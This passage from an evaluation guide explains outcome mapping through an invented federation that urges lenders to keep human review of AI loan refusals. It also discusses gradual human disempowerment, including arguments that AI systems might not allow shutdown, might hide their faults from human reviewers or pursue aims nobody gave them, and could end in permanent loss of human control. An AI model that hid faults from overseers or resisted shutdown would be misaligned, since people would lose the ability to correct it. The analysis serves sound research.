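| Contributing factors | The federation's training day in February; a vendor update in April that made logging easier |
| Evidence | Screenshots from three lenders, a phone call with the fourth |
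| Unexpected change | One lender now uses the log to set officers a daily quota of files |
| Next steps | Ask the vendor how many customers elsewhere switched on logging; raise the quota with the lender's credit manager |

In the strategy journal, the team writes down what it did and with whom, what resources it used, and how well it thinks the activity worked. The federation might record that 14 officers from nine lenders came to its training day.

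The programme keeps only one performance journal, because the journal covers how the programme itself operates. Earl and colleagues suggest eight practices to monitor, such as looking for new opportunities, keeping the support of senior managers, and asking well-informed outsiders for honest opinions. Outsiders can say things that partners may be unable or unwilling to say. The federation might ask a retired loan officer, who has no employer to protect.

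If a partner shows no change on a marker, the team should ask whether the problem is the marker or its own strategy. The team may not have done what it planned, or the partner's situation may have changed so much that the marker no longer describes a desirable change. For lenders, what their rivals do matters most in that situation, so the federation should note at every meeting whether any lender has cut its reviewers since the last one.

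Earl and colleagues suggest meeting every two to three months. With longer gaps, people remember only the highlights, and with shorter ones they may be discouraged by how slowly partners change. They estimate that one person needs about half a day to prepare each meeting. A team can save time by discussing its partners without writing much down, but it will then have to rely mostly on memory if it later has to defend a claim about its influence.

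Most of the information comes from the people who run the programme. Earl and colleagues accept that staff might hide failures, but say, without giving figures, that in IDRC's experience staff are often harder on themselves than an external evaluator would be. IDRC's staff also worked for an agency that wanted to learn from its programmes, whereas a six-person institute may need a good report to win its next grant. A simple check is for the partner and the team to rate the same markers separately, then discuss any disagreements.

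### What a rating can hide

A team can rate a marker by how many partners show the behaviour or by how far they have progressed. In Earl and colleagues' example of the first method, "high" means at least 80% of the partners show it, "medium" means 50% to 79%, and "low" means fewer. In their example of the second, "high" means a partner has taken specific action towards the outcome, "medium" means it is passive or there is nothing negative to report, and "low" means it has ignored the goal or acted against it. Readers need to know which method the team used, because "medium" could describe a market where 13 of 20 lenders keep logs or one lender that has done nothing.

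Earl and colleagues also let teams turn a journal into a score out of 100. They warn that a score of 21 or 43 means nothing without the earlier scores, and that teams should not use scores to compare partners with very different markers or starting points.

Donors often still want a single figure. In the logical framework it agreed with its donor, the Sanitation and Hygiene Applied Research for Equity (SHARE) consortium reported the percentage of progress markers met. A British government procurement document, *Sanitation and Hygiene Research Programme Consortium (SHARE)*, describes the consortium as a £16 million programme that began in 2010 and was due to close in December 2018. A percentage fits easily into a framework built around numerical targets, and the donor can track it from year to year. But it can hide large differences, as in this invented example of two deployers with 15 markers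 each.

| | "Expect" markers met (of 4) | "Like" markers met (of 8) | "Love" markers met (of 3) | Share of all markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Deployer B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Deployer A keeps its records in order but has not changed how it makes decisions. Deployer B has changed more, and may, for example, have refused to hand over a decision that a rival had already handed over. If the team gives one point for an "expect" marker, two for a "like" and three for a "love", A scores 4 out of 29 and B scores 8. But those weights are arbitrary, and they hide that B has skipped three basic steps. If one of them was keeping a log, B may be unable to prove that its officers read anything. Reporting the three counts separately would be better, and would take no more space in a donor's table than one percentage.

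### The method's record in practice

Accountability in Tanzania (AcT) is among the best-documented programmes to have used outcome mapping. The £31 million programme supported civil society groups that pressed the government to answer to its citizens. Britain was the main funder, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG managed it. *Outcome mapping – a breadth of uses* (2013), by the KPMG advisers Thati and Keeler, lists 26 grantees, while *Assessing the Value of Outcome Mapping in Strengthening AcT Partners*, by MacDonald and Miner, lists 29.

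At first KPMG's staff used outcome mapping only with the grantees, and reported to the donor through an ordinary logical framework. That framework captured major steps such as new laws but missed smaller ones, such as officials starting to engage seriously with campaigners, so the staff rewrote its indicators. They also began to enter each example of progress from the grantees' reports into a database, sorted by indicator, organisation and sector. For each indicator, the donor received the number of examples and a short description of each. Staff could sort the examples by stage, from a promise in a speech to a draft law to a law that had passed.

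The counts are easy to misread. One example reported to the donor was the labour minister telling a parliamentary session that work on a new pension policy was under way, which is easy for a minister to say. Grantees that write longer reports may appear to achieve more. The counts also don't show whether the grantees influenced any of the changes.

KPMG's staff also wrote progress markers for the grantees themselves, covering things like financial management and willingness to learn, and recorded dated observations against these markers. Thati and Keeler admit that it was hard for staff to stay objective about organisations they worked with so closely. The staff tried to correct for this by making observations over time, checking one another's judgements and bringing in outside reviewers.

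The strongest evidence for the method comes from a 2012 review by Simon Hearn for ODI, which Thati and Keeler quote. Hearn found clear evidence that monitoring was changing the plans of the two grantees that had used outcome mapping longest. One noticed from its journals that media coverage was doing more than its other strategies to make the government's forestry division act on illegal activities, so it worked more with the media. The other had expected community leaders to respond to citizens' demands. When its journals showed that they weren't, it started a pilot to support the leaders directly. These cases show that journals can lead an organisation to change its strategy, but not that the new strategies worked better.

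The method also took a lot of time and energy, which is why the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *Accountability in Tanzania Phase 1* calls it "not for the faint-hearted". *Independent Evaluation of AcT* (2015), by the consultancy Itad, reports some evidence that grantees still needed help using it at local level, within consortia and with their own boundary partners. Itad also thought that KPMG could manage only a limited number of grantees this way, because the programme's value came from direct contact with them. A federation with 40 lenders could face the same limit.

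For their 2009 study of outcome mapping in six countries, Jones and Hearn interviewed users by telephone, read project documents and discussed their findings with the project teams. They found that whether staff took up the method depended most on support from donors and senior managers. In *Learning about the effects of development education programmes*, Van Ongevalle, Huyse and Van Petegem report on action research with ten Belgian organisations, which studied their own practice in order to improve it. Between 2010 and 2013 the organisations explored several ways of monitoring their work, including outcome mapping.

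Most of this evidence comes from people who chose the method, managed a programme that used it or were advising others on it, so programmes that gave up on the journals after a few months are less likely to appear. The Tanzanian and six-country studies also did not compare programmes that used the method with similar ones that did not. They support the modest claim that teams that keep journals sometimes notice a strategy is failing and change it. The evidence is even weaker for rival firms, since the Tanzanian groups were mostly trying to influence officials, who do not lose customers when they agree to change.

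### Whether the programme helped

Suppose the federation contacts 20 lenders about keeping a register of the decisions they hand to AI, and a year later 12 of them keep one. In a neighbouring region, where the federation contacted nobody, 11 of 20 lenders also keep one. The practice has spread, which may be good for borrowers in both regions, but the federation's contribution is doubtful because the difference is only one lender. With groups this small, the results are consistent with the federation's work having raised the share of lenders keeping a register by as much as 36 percentage points, or lowered it by as much as 26. If the true effect were five points, the federation would need about 1,500 lenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

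Knowing how many lenders in each group kept registers at the start would help. If two of the contacted lenders and eight of the others did, the contacted group gained ten and the other group only three. Earl and colleagues ask teams to record each partner's starting position, but the federation would have no journal for lenders it has never met. It would have to survey both regions before its first meeting.

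Even then the comparison could mislead. Lenders in the second region might have copied their registers from the first, in which case the comparison would understate the federation's effect. Or the federation might have contacted lenders that were already interested.

Competition makes comparison harder still when both groups serve the same market. Suppose the contacted lenders keep their officers and together read 5,000 more refusals a year, while their rivals drop their officers, win customers by answering faster, and read 5,000 fewer. An evaluator who looked only at the difference between the groups would see a gain of 10,000 refusals and report a large success, even though the lenders as a whole read no more than before.

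How a change happened can be better evidence of what caused it than the number of lenders that made it. Suppose the federation's register template has an unusual column naming who may scrutinise each decision. If registers in the other region have the same column, lenders there probably copied it. If the registers in both regions resemble a standard form from a vendor's update, the vendor is the more likely explanation.

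A claim of contribution is easy to abuse, because a programme that was in touch with a partner when the partner changed can nearly always say that it helped. The team should therefore decide what evidence would lead it to withdraw the claim.

### Outcome harvesting

Outcome harvesting starts with a change and works backwards to identify what contributed to it. Causal Map (2026), a company that makes software for analysing causal claims, describes how three published evaluations used the method. In one, of a global programme by the Dutch aid organisation Oxfam Novib, the evaluators corresponded with each partner organisation, usually for two or three rounds. Together they agreed on what had changed, when and where, why it mattered and what the partner had contributed. The evaluators budgeted an average of 11.5 hours per partner, but some partners spent two to four times as long.

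The evaluators then asked independent people who knew about the changes whether the descriptions were accurate, a step called substantiation. They tried to check 112 outcomes, got responses on 66 and could not reach anybody about the other 46. Respondents fully supported 30 of the descriptions, partly supported 21, gave mixed answers on 12 and disagreed with three. The fully supported descriptions make up only 27% of the outcomes the evaluators tried to check, so the small number of disagreements does not show near-unanimous support.

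Causal Map gives two possible explanations for the low rate of disagreement. The descriptions may have been accurate, or the checkers may have been reluctant to disagree because they had been nominated by the organisations whose accounts they were checking. The federation could avoid this problem by having someone else, such as the regulator, choose the checkers, and by picking the outcomes to check at random.

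In another evaluation, of ActionAid Denmark's work on tax justice, participants estimated their contribution to each outcome as a percentage. Most estimates were above 60%, and nineteen were 80%. Independent people then rated 18 of the outcomes and gave a lower figure for only three, though in one case they gave 50% where the participant had claimed 90%. The evaluator also lowered some estimates that had little support in the documents. The participants' percentages are less precise than they look, because they are judgements by people with an interest in the answer, and because it is unclear what it means to have contributed 80% of a new law when several groups campaigned for it.

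A harvest is also unsuitable for calculating a success rate. Oxfam Novib's partners reported outcomes they considered among their ten most significant, so the collection leaves out most of what they tried and failed to change. The ActionAid participants tried to make their harvest more complete by checking the whole set for missing subjects and adding outcomes the following week. That makes the list more representative of what changed, but it still doesn't show how often the work failed.

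Harvesting is most useful to the federation for finding changes it did not plan. The lender that turned its log into a daily quota would not appear under any progress marker, but the evaluators would find it through a harvest if they asked about unwelcome changes as well as welcome ones.

### Testing other explanations

Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020), in *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research*, add a test of alternative explanations, which they say outcome mapping lacks. They combine outcome mapping's spheres, focus on specific actors and graded markers with a theory of change, an account of how a project's work should lead to its intended results.

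The project team writes this theory with the evaluators, ideally at a two-day workshop that includes other stakeholders. For each change, they decide what evidence would support or refute it. The evaluators then read documents and interview people, starting with general questions about the problem and what has influenced it, and asking about the project only later. In the lending case, they might ask a credit manager why the lender started logging files, and only afterward mention the federation. A manager who brings up the training unprompted gives stronger evidence than one who agrees, when asked, that it helped.

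Finally, Belcher and colleagues make separate judgments about whether a change happened and whether the project contributed to it. They also rate the strength of the evidence. For the federation, the results might look like this invented example.

| Change | Did it happen? | Federation's contribution | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders log which files officers open | Partly | Unclear: the vendor's update may explain it | Medium |
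| Lenders keep a register of delegated decisions | Partly | Indirect: some copied it from lenders that came to the training | Medium |
| One lender refuses to drop its officers after a rival does | Yes | Clear: the board's minutes cite the federation's loan scheme | High |

The federation would learn more from this table than from a list of achievements. It could stop funding logging, which the vendor seems to be spreading anyway, and expand the loan scheme.

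Belcher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. If the project team writes its theory after the event, it may include whatever happened, which makes the theory look more accurate than it was. People are poor judges of which of several influences changed their minds. The project team also chooses most of the interviewees, so it may leave out its critics. Finally, evaluators can come too early, before changes have developed, or too late, when people have forgotten or left.

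Belcher and colleagues' evaluations took about a year on average, partly because they involved several countries and languages. The federation could instead test only the one or two claims that its next decision depends on.

### When companies withhold data

Much of the evidence about AI use is in company records, and companies decide what to release, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. A small federation would probably get less information from its lenders than METR got from Anthropic.

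Missing data can distort ratings. Suppose eight of 20 lenders share their logs, and the logs show that officers at six read refusals. The federation might report that 75% of lenders read refusals, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 12 read them. Lenders that read few files have more reason to keep their logs private, so the true figure is probably below 75%. The federation should rate lenders without data as "no evidence", instead of leaving them out or counting them as "low".

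The federation also has evidence that lenders cannot withhold, because its members apply for loans and can report when they applied and when the answer came. A refusal within 40 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a refusal two days later is little evidence that somebody did, since a lender could delay its answers.

A company that will not give data to the team may still give it to someone both sides trust. An auditor could see each lender's logs and tell the federation only how many lenders met the marker. If a lender stops sharing its figures, the federation should record that as a change in behaviour, along with any reason the lender gives.

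### When partners or the team game the measure

If a lender knows that the federation counts how many files officers open, it can tell its officers to open every file for a second. The marker would then show full compliance even if nobody read the files. The federation could detect this by planting files with known mistakes, provided the lender doesn't know which files they are. The federation should therefore agree openly with lenders on what it will measure, but keep the test files secret and change them each time.

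It should also be careful about tying money to its own ratings. The loan scheme does this deliberately, which gives lenders more to gain by misleading it, so it needs stronger evidence than the journal, such as an auditor's test.

A team under pressure to show results can also game the measure, because it is free to revise its progress markers and can remove the ones it is failing. If it has met 4 of 15 markers, it can declare five of the others out of date and report 4 of 10, which raises its score from 27% to 40% although no partner has changed. The team should keep the original list, give a reason for every marker it drops, and report both figures.

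### When conditions change between meetings

Meetings held two to three months apart can miss changes in AI. A team that met in early July 2026 and again in early September could have found OpenAI training normally both times and missed the pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

The team can catch such changes by recording and dating events as they happen, then using the meeting to interpret them. It can also agree in advance on which events call for an extra meeting. For the federation, these might include a lender cutting its review team, a vendor changing a default setting, or the regulator proposing a new rule. Extra meetings would take staff time, so the list should be short.

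The systems also change. Suppose officers overturned 8% of refusals in March and 4% in June. The fall might mean that they had become less attentive, or that the vendor had installed a better model in May. The team should record the software version alongside every figure in the journal, and repeat the test with planted files after each major update.

### How AI governance organisations judge their influence

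Funders of AI governance work rarely publish evidence of which officials or companies behaved differently, or of whether they would have done so anyway. Neither AI4D's output score nor the reflections the European AI & Society Fund collected from its grantees provide this evidence.

Funders concerned with catastrophic AI risk may never know whether a particular grant helped to prevent a catastrophe. They can count papers and citations, but these don't show whether anyone with power over AI acted on the research. One former head of a US advocacy group complains that the large AI safety funders judge most governance grants informally, without written criteria, and that his own group never knew what results its donors expected. He depended on such grants and wants funders to support more advocacy, so he has an interest in the matter.

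His remedy is written scoring, which he used in grant competitions for homelessness services. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Scoring makes the funder's priorities clear, and he would let funders override the total if they explained why. But influence is much harder to count than apartments. An advocacy group that earned points for meeting officials would have a reason to hold more meetings, even if the meetings had no influence.

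Progress markers could give funders written criteria without rewarding activity for its own sake. A funder and an advocacy group might agree that they would expect to see legislators' staff ask the group for information, like to see them send it draft bills for comment, and love to see a committee adopt an amendment the group proposed. A journal would also record who else had asked for the amendment.

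The difference shows in how the invented research institute could report its workshops for the procurement office:

- As outputs: "We held six workshops for 40 procurement officers."
- As a reflection: "Our workshops greatly increased officers' understanding of human review."
- As a journal entry: "In March, two officers wrote human review into a tender, using our wording. One says she would have done so anyway, because the ministry had just issued guidance."

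The journal entry is the least flattering to the institute but the most useful to its funder, which could use it to ask whether the ministry's guidance would be enough without the workshops. But the institute has little reason to write an honest entry if doing so could cost it the next grant. Jones and Hearn concluded that outcome mapping needs trust between donors and the people they fund. A funder could build some of that trust by judging grantees partly on how well they explain their failures, and by paying for outside checks on a random sample of their claims.

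## When every partner changes and the risk remains

Suppose the federation of small businesses keeps honest journals for six years, and at the end every lender it works with meets every marker. The federation still wouldn't know whether people have more say over lending in the region than when it started. Its journals cover only the lenders it works with, and any conclusion about the whole market depends on an argument the team made in its first workshop.

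Earl and colleagues accept that teams argue for this link rather than measure it. They defend it by arguing that every change in the state of the world has matching changes in behaviour. This is a good reason to think the right behaviour is necessary, but it doesn't show that the right behaviour is enough, especially when a programme tracks only the people it deals with.

Evaluators have long known that partners can change while the underlying problem remains. Earl and colleagues quote Edward Suchman, who wrote in 1967 that perhaps most public service work went into intermediate goals that seemed only very indirectly related to the ultimate ones. Outcome mapping doesn't help a team choose its cause, so a team that has misunderstood its problem can complete all twelve steps without discovering the mistake.

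### When the partners lose ground

In a hypothetical market, a programme's partner firms leave 60% of their decisions to people, and other firms leave 10%. The partners have 80% of the market, so people make half of all decisions. Then customers leave the partners until they have 50% of the market. Every firm works as it did before, but people now make 35% of all decisions. The table adds two more cases.

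| | Partners' market share | Partners' decisions left to people | Other firms' decisions left to people | All decisions made by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Partners shrink and change nothing | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Partners shrink and leave more to people | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| What partners would need to make up the loss | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

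In the third row, the programme has succeeded by its own standard, yet people make a smaller share of the market's decisions than at the start. To offset the effect of losing customers on that share, the partners would have to leave 90% of their decisions to people, which would probably lose them more customers.

People's share of decisions can fall even if the partners lose no business. Suppose the market grows from 1,000 decisions a month to 1,600 and the other firms win all the growth. The partners still make 800 decisions, with people making 480 of them. At the other firms, people make 80 decisions instead of 20. People's total rises from 500 to 560, but their share falls from 50% to 35%. A team that counted only the number of decisions people made would report progress. That number matters for loan officers' jobs, but people's influence over who gets credit depends on their share.

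The competition game predicts a shift of this kind, because a firm that keeps human review loses business to one that doesn't. GideonF (2025) makes a similar argument in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a summary of unfinished research: organisations whose people ever shut down their AI systems may lose out to those that never do, so either the people in charge stop using their veto or fully automated organisations take over. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people influential, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Neither argument is backed by data, and the effect would be weaker where customers prefer a human decision or one rule binds every firm.

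Factors other than market share could also work against the partners. A lender could leave 60% of its decisions to people but give them only the small loans and hand the large ones to software. Measures that protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that regulates culture to shield people from harmful AI content gains power over how they understand the world, and so becomes less accountable to them. A programme that persuaded a ministry to adopt such rules could meet all its markers and still reduce people's influence.

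Familiar procedures can also continue after they stop serving their purpose. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elections still take place but representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend, and after about thirty years democracy survives only in form. A journal that recorded only whether votes took place would not show this change.

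### Who answers for the end result

Blaming the federation for the fall to 35% would be unfair, because it can't stop an online lender from opening in another region. The manual's argument against judging a program by its impact applies here too. A funder that judged the federation on the whole market would also give it a reason to work only with lenders that were growing anyway.

But a team can measure something without being judged on it. The federation could report the share of the market's decisions made by people each year beside its journals, and its funder could agree not to treat a fall as the federation's failure. The funder may also support a programme that works with the regulator and another that works with software vendors. If the share keeps falling while all three meet their progress markers, the funder has reason to doubt the plan that connects them.

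### When learning comes too late

In a water project, a team can usually recover from a wrong argument. If the committee looks after the filters and people still fall ill, somebody can test the river, find the factory upstream and change the plan. People may have suffered in the meantime, but the village can still use what the team learned.

Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of human influence that is "effectively irreversible", partly because it could weaken the usual ways of correcting mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to a permanent loss.

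GideonF tries to explain how people could lose the ability to reverse course even if engineers knew how to build powerful AI systems that let people switch them off, though some systems in use might not allow this. Shutting the systems down might be catastrophic once daily life depends on them. Laws might give AI systems rights that are hard to repeal. People might also never coordinate a shutdown, since each would gain by letting the others shut down first. These are short sketches in a post that invites criticism, so they show how the loss might become permanent, but not that it is likely.

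If the loss could be permanent, some measures have to come early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It argues that governments must pass such a tax while they still depend on their citizens' work, because they will have no incentive later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly to be noticed before people have given up their authority. It leaves methods for detecting the decline to future research.

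A lender that dropped its officers could hire and train new ones, but this becomes harder as other lenders drop theirs, because fewer people are left who can teach the work. Rehearsing without the system therefore protects against a mistake in the programme's own reasoning as well as a fault in the software.

### Critics and defenders of the diagnosis

Everything so far assumes that gradual disempowerment is a real danger. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the convincing versions of this danger less distinctive than they look. He thinks they either rely on misalignment, meaning AI systems that don't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power.

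He goes through the economy, culture and the state in turn:

- **Economy.** People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax it and give the money to people.
- **Culture.** AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those whom AI manipulated would do visibly badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing.
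- **State.** A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Davidson doubts that they would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

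Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might make better decisions and even increase people's control over events, so he thinks refusing to hand decisions over could be "a grave mistake". He would leave most of the work on this problem until later, because a coup might succeed before anyone could respond, but a gradual loss of control would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and people could use more capable AI to deal with it.

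Other critics question the assumptions behind disempowerment. In a comment on GideonF's post, Davidmanheim objects that disempowerment implies losing control that people now have, yet nobody has defined that control. Even today, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, and he argues that AI had little to do with why companies ignored laws or why power was concentrated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment, like those of a technological singularity, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, firms would have less reason to hand AI the decisions that people still made.

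In a post that partly answers Davidson, GideonF assumes that engineers know how to build even powerful AI systems that let people shut them down, that these systems generally do what their users want to some extent, and that leaders may have superhuman advisers who don't scheme against them. Leaders might still give up control because they believe shutting an AI down would be wrong, or because they trust an AI successor more than a human one. David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper with Kulveit, says in a reply to Davidmanheim that he largely sees disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, and gives algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples.

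Davidson's suggestion of taxing AI income also depends on a government that still answers to its citizens, which is one of the things Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The two sides are closer on what happens to most people. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as a claim that most people will lose influence while the owners of capital and AI systems keep theirs. Whether a few executives are still in charge may make little difference to a shopkeeper who can't get anyone to read her loan application.

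Davidson's advice to wait is harder to accept because it relies on people noticing the loss while they can still act. Growth could hide the loss, and the lenders show that people can see a problem, want to solve it and still each make it worse. He is right that a few dozen leaders would find it easier to coordinate than thousands of firms. Nobody has the evidence to settle the dispute, and a lending team won't settle it either.

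### What a wrong diagnosis does to the markers

Partners act on the markers, so a wrong diagnosis leads them to make the wrong changes. Suppose software alone wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, but lenders that keep their officers wrongly refuse 4% because tired officers overrule correct results. If those lenders handle 50,000 applications a year, the federation's success means 1,000 more applicants are wrongly refused each year, and many of them may be its own members.

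The table shows how some of the markers for lenders and developers would fare if the critics were right. The judgements are illustrative.

| If this is true | These markers would still help | This marker could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes better decisions than officers and stays under control | Keeping a register of delegated decisions; planting mistakes to test the officers | Lenders refusing to hand over a decision that a rival has handed over |
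| A few people gain most of the power over AI | Letting outside evaluators publish freely | Developers agreeing on common limits, which could protect the leading companies |
| AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them | Logging what officers open; rehearsing without the system | Adding officers to read files, if the system hides its faults from them |

A cautious team would start with markers that help under several diagnoses, such as the register and the rehearsals. Little is lost by using them if gradual disempowerment turns out to be a false alarm. But the markers that deal most directly with competition, such as refusing a delegation that a rival has made, depend most on the diagnosis being right. A team that drops them out of caution may have few markers left that would change the market.

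### Measures of human influence

A measure of the end state would help a team notice when its partners succeed and the market still moves the wrong way. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures besides the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. These are proposals without results, and some would be hard to interpret. Laws, for example, were often complicated before AI.

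*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary AI testing doesn't fill the gap. Benchmarks are standard tests that show how often a model gives the right answer, but not how people act on its answers or what that does to society over time. The paper calls for field tests and programme evaluations, starting with a theory of change, but offers no measure of human influence.

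*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt at measurement so far. The team, partly from Anthropic, included two of the original paper's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for people whose beliefs became less accurate, whose value judgements were no longer their own, or whose actions went against their values.

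Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to cause these effects. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because users who regret something may never tell the chatbot. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to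 distort a user's view of reality.

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Conversations with such potential also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings from users. In feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

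Anthropic's own models rated the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model could rate a "moderate" conversation "severe" and still be within one level. This matters because so few conversations are severe.

The bigger problem for the federation is that the study measures something else. It covers conversations with a chatbot, and an applicant whom software refuses in 40 seconds never has one. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had a rate below 1%, yet He and colleagues found that people are reviewing a shrinking share of the work in programming. Sharma and colleagues also exclude the loss of a skill unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so sailors with GPS are no less empowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars. An officer who can no longer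 read a set of accounts might not count as disempowered either. Sharma and colleagues say the original scenario describes a more permanent and structural loss than the one they measured.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a mathematical score for people's power, based on what they could achieve given their options, the likely consequences and a wide range of goals they might have. It then combines the scores across people and over time. The result is meant as an objective for an AI system to increase, rather than a way to track a country. The paper leaves open how to count one person's ability to affect what others can achieve, which makes up much of political and business influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a simpler scale as shorthand, on which 0 means no meaningful human agency and 1 means strong influence. It notes that any rating involves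 value judgements, and it leaves unresolved how influence is spread among people.

The federation can at least estimate what share of loan refusals in its own market a person has read. Its members borrow from partner lenders and from others, so it could sample refusals from both. It would also need each lender's market share, to tell whether a fall happened because lenders changed or because customers moved between them. The estimate would reveal a fall like the one from 50% to 35%, though it wouldn't measure human influence over civilisation.

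### Stop conditions

A measure is of little use if the team can always explain a bad result away. The manual's worksheet for monitoring meetings asks which strategies a team should drop because they have produced nothing or cost too much. It has no question about what would make the team give up the whole approach. The federation could write such conditions down at the start:

- If the market's human-decided share falls below an agreed level while the partners meet their markers, the federation stops recruiting lenders and spends the money on persuading the regulator.
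- If two yearly tests in a row show that officers make the software's decisions worse, it drops the markers that require routine reading.
- If most lenders privately say they would oppose a rule that bound everyone, it stops treating the problem as competitive delegation.

The agreed level has to allow for delay. Suppose the federation thinks people must make at least 40% of the region's decisions for there to be enough officers to train new ones. Its partners lose five points of market share a year, so the human-decided share falls by 2.5 points a year, from 50% to 40% after four years. The regulator needs two years to bring in a rule, so the federation must start its campaign by the end of year two. If figures come out a year late, the latest one then will be 47.5%, for year one, so the federation has to act on that figure instead of waiting for 40%.

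Acting this early is difficult because a fall from 50% to 47.5% is hard to distinguish from chance. The federation would need to check about 6,300 decisions each year to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 40% is also a guess. Kulveit and colleagues include among their open research questions the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically weak. A team with a small budget may have to act on weaker evidence, and should decide beforehand how many false alarms it will accept.

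Staff who would lose their jobs shouldn't decide alone whether the programme has met a stop condition. The funder or an outside reviewer could decide with them, and the federation could publish the conditions so that members would notice any change. Publishing a commitment doesn't guarantee that an organisation will keep it, as Anthropic showed when it removed its pledge to pause.

### Reviewing the diagnosis

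The manual includes a worksheet for reviewing a programme's logic once the journals hold a substantial amount of data. The team rereads its vision, mission, list of partners, outcome challenges and markers, and asks whether each still makes sense. Earl and colleagues let the team decide how often to do this, and advise it to seek outside opinions from partners, experts, managers and donors.

Their questions include whether the vision still reflects the team's dream and whether the mission is the greatest contribution the team can make. None of them covers whether the team's account of the problem is true. A team working on a disputed risk should add that question. It also needs evidence from outside its journals, because it chose the markers on the assumption that the diagnosis was right. For example, records of how many files officers read can't show whether reading them does any good.

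Partners and donors have usually accepted the diagnosis, so the team should also invite somebody who rejects it. The federation could ask a critic who favours delegation what she expects in the lending market over the next three years, and write her predictions beside its own. She might predict that wrongful refusals will fall at the lenders that dropped their officers, and that those lenders could bring people back within a few months if they had to. The federation might predict that wrongful refusals will rise for unusual businesses, and that lenders won't be able to process applications when the software fails. Independent checks of refused files and a rehearsal at a willing lender would test both sets of predictions. If the critic proved right, the federation would have to rewrite its outcome challenge as well as its markers.
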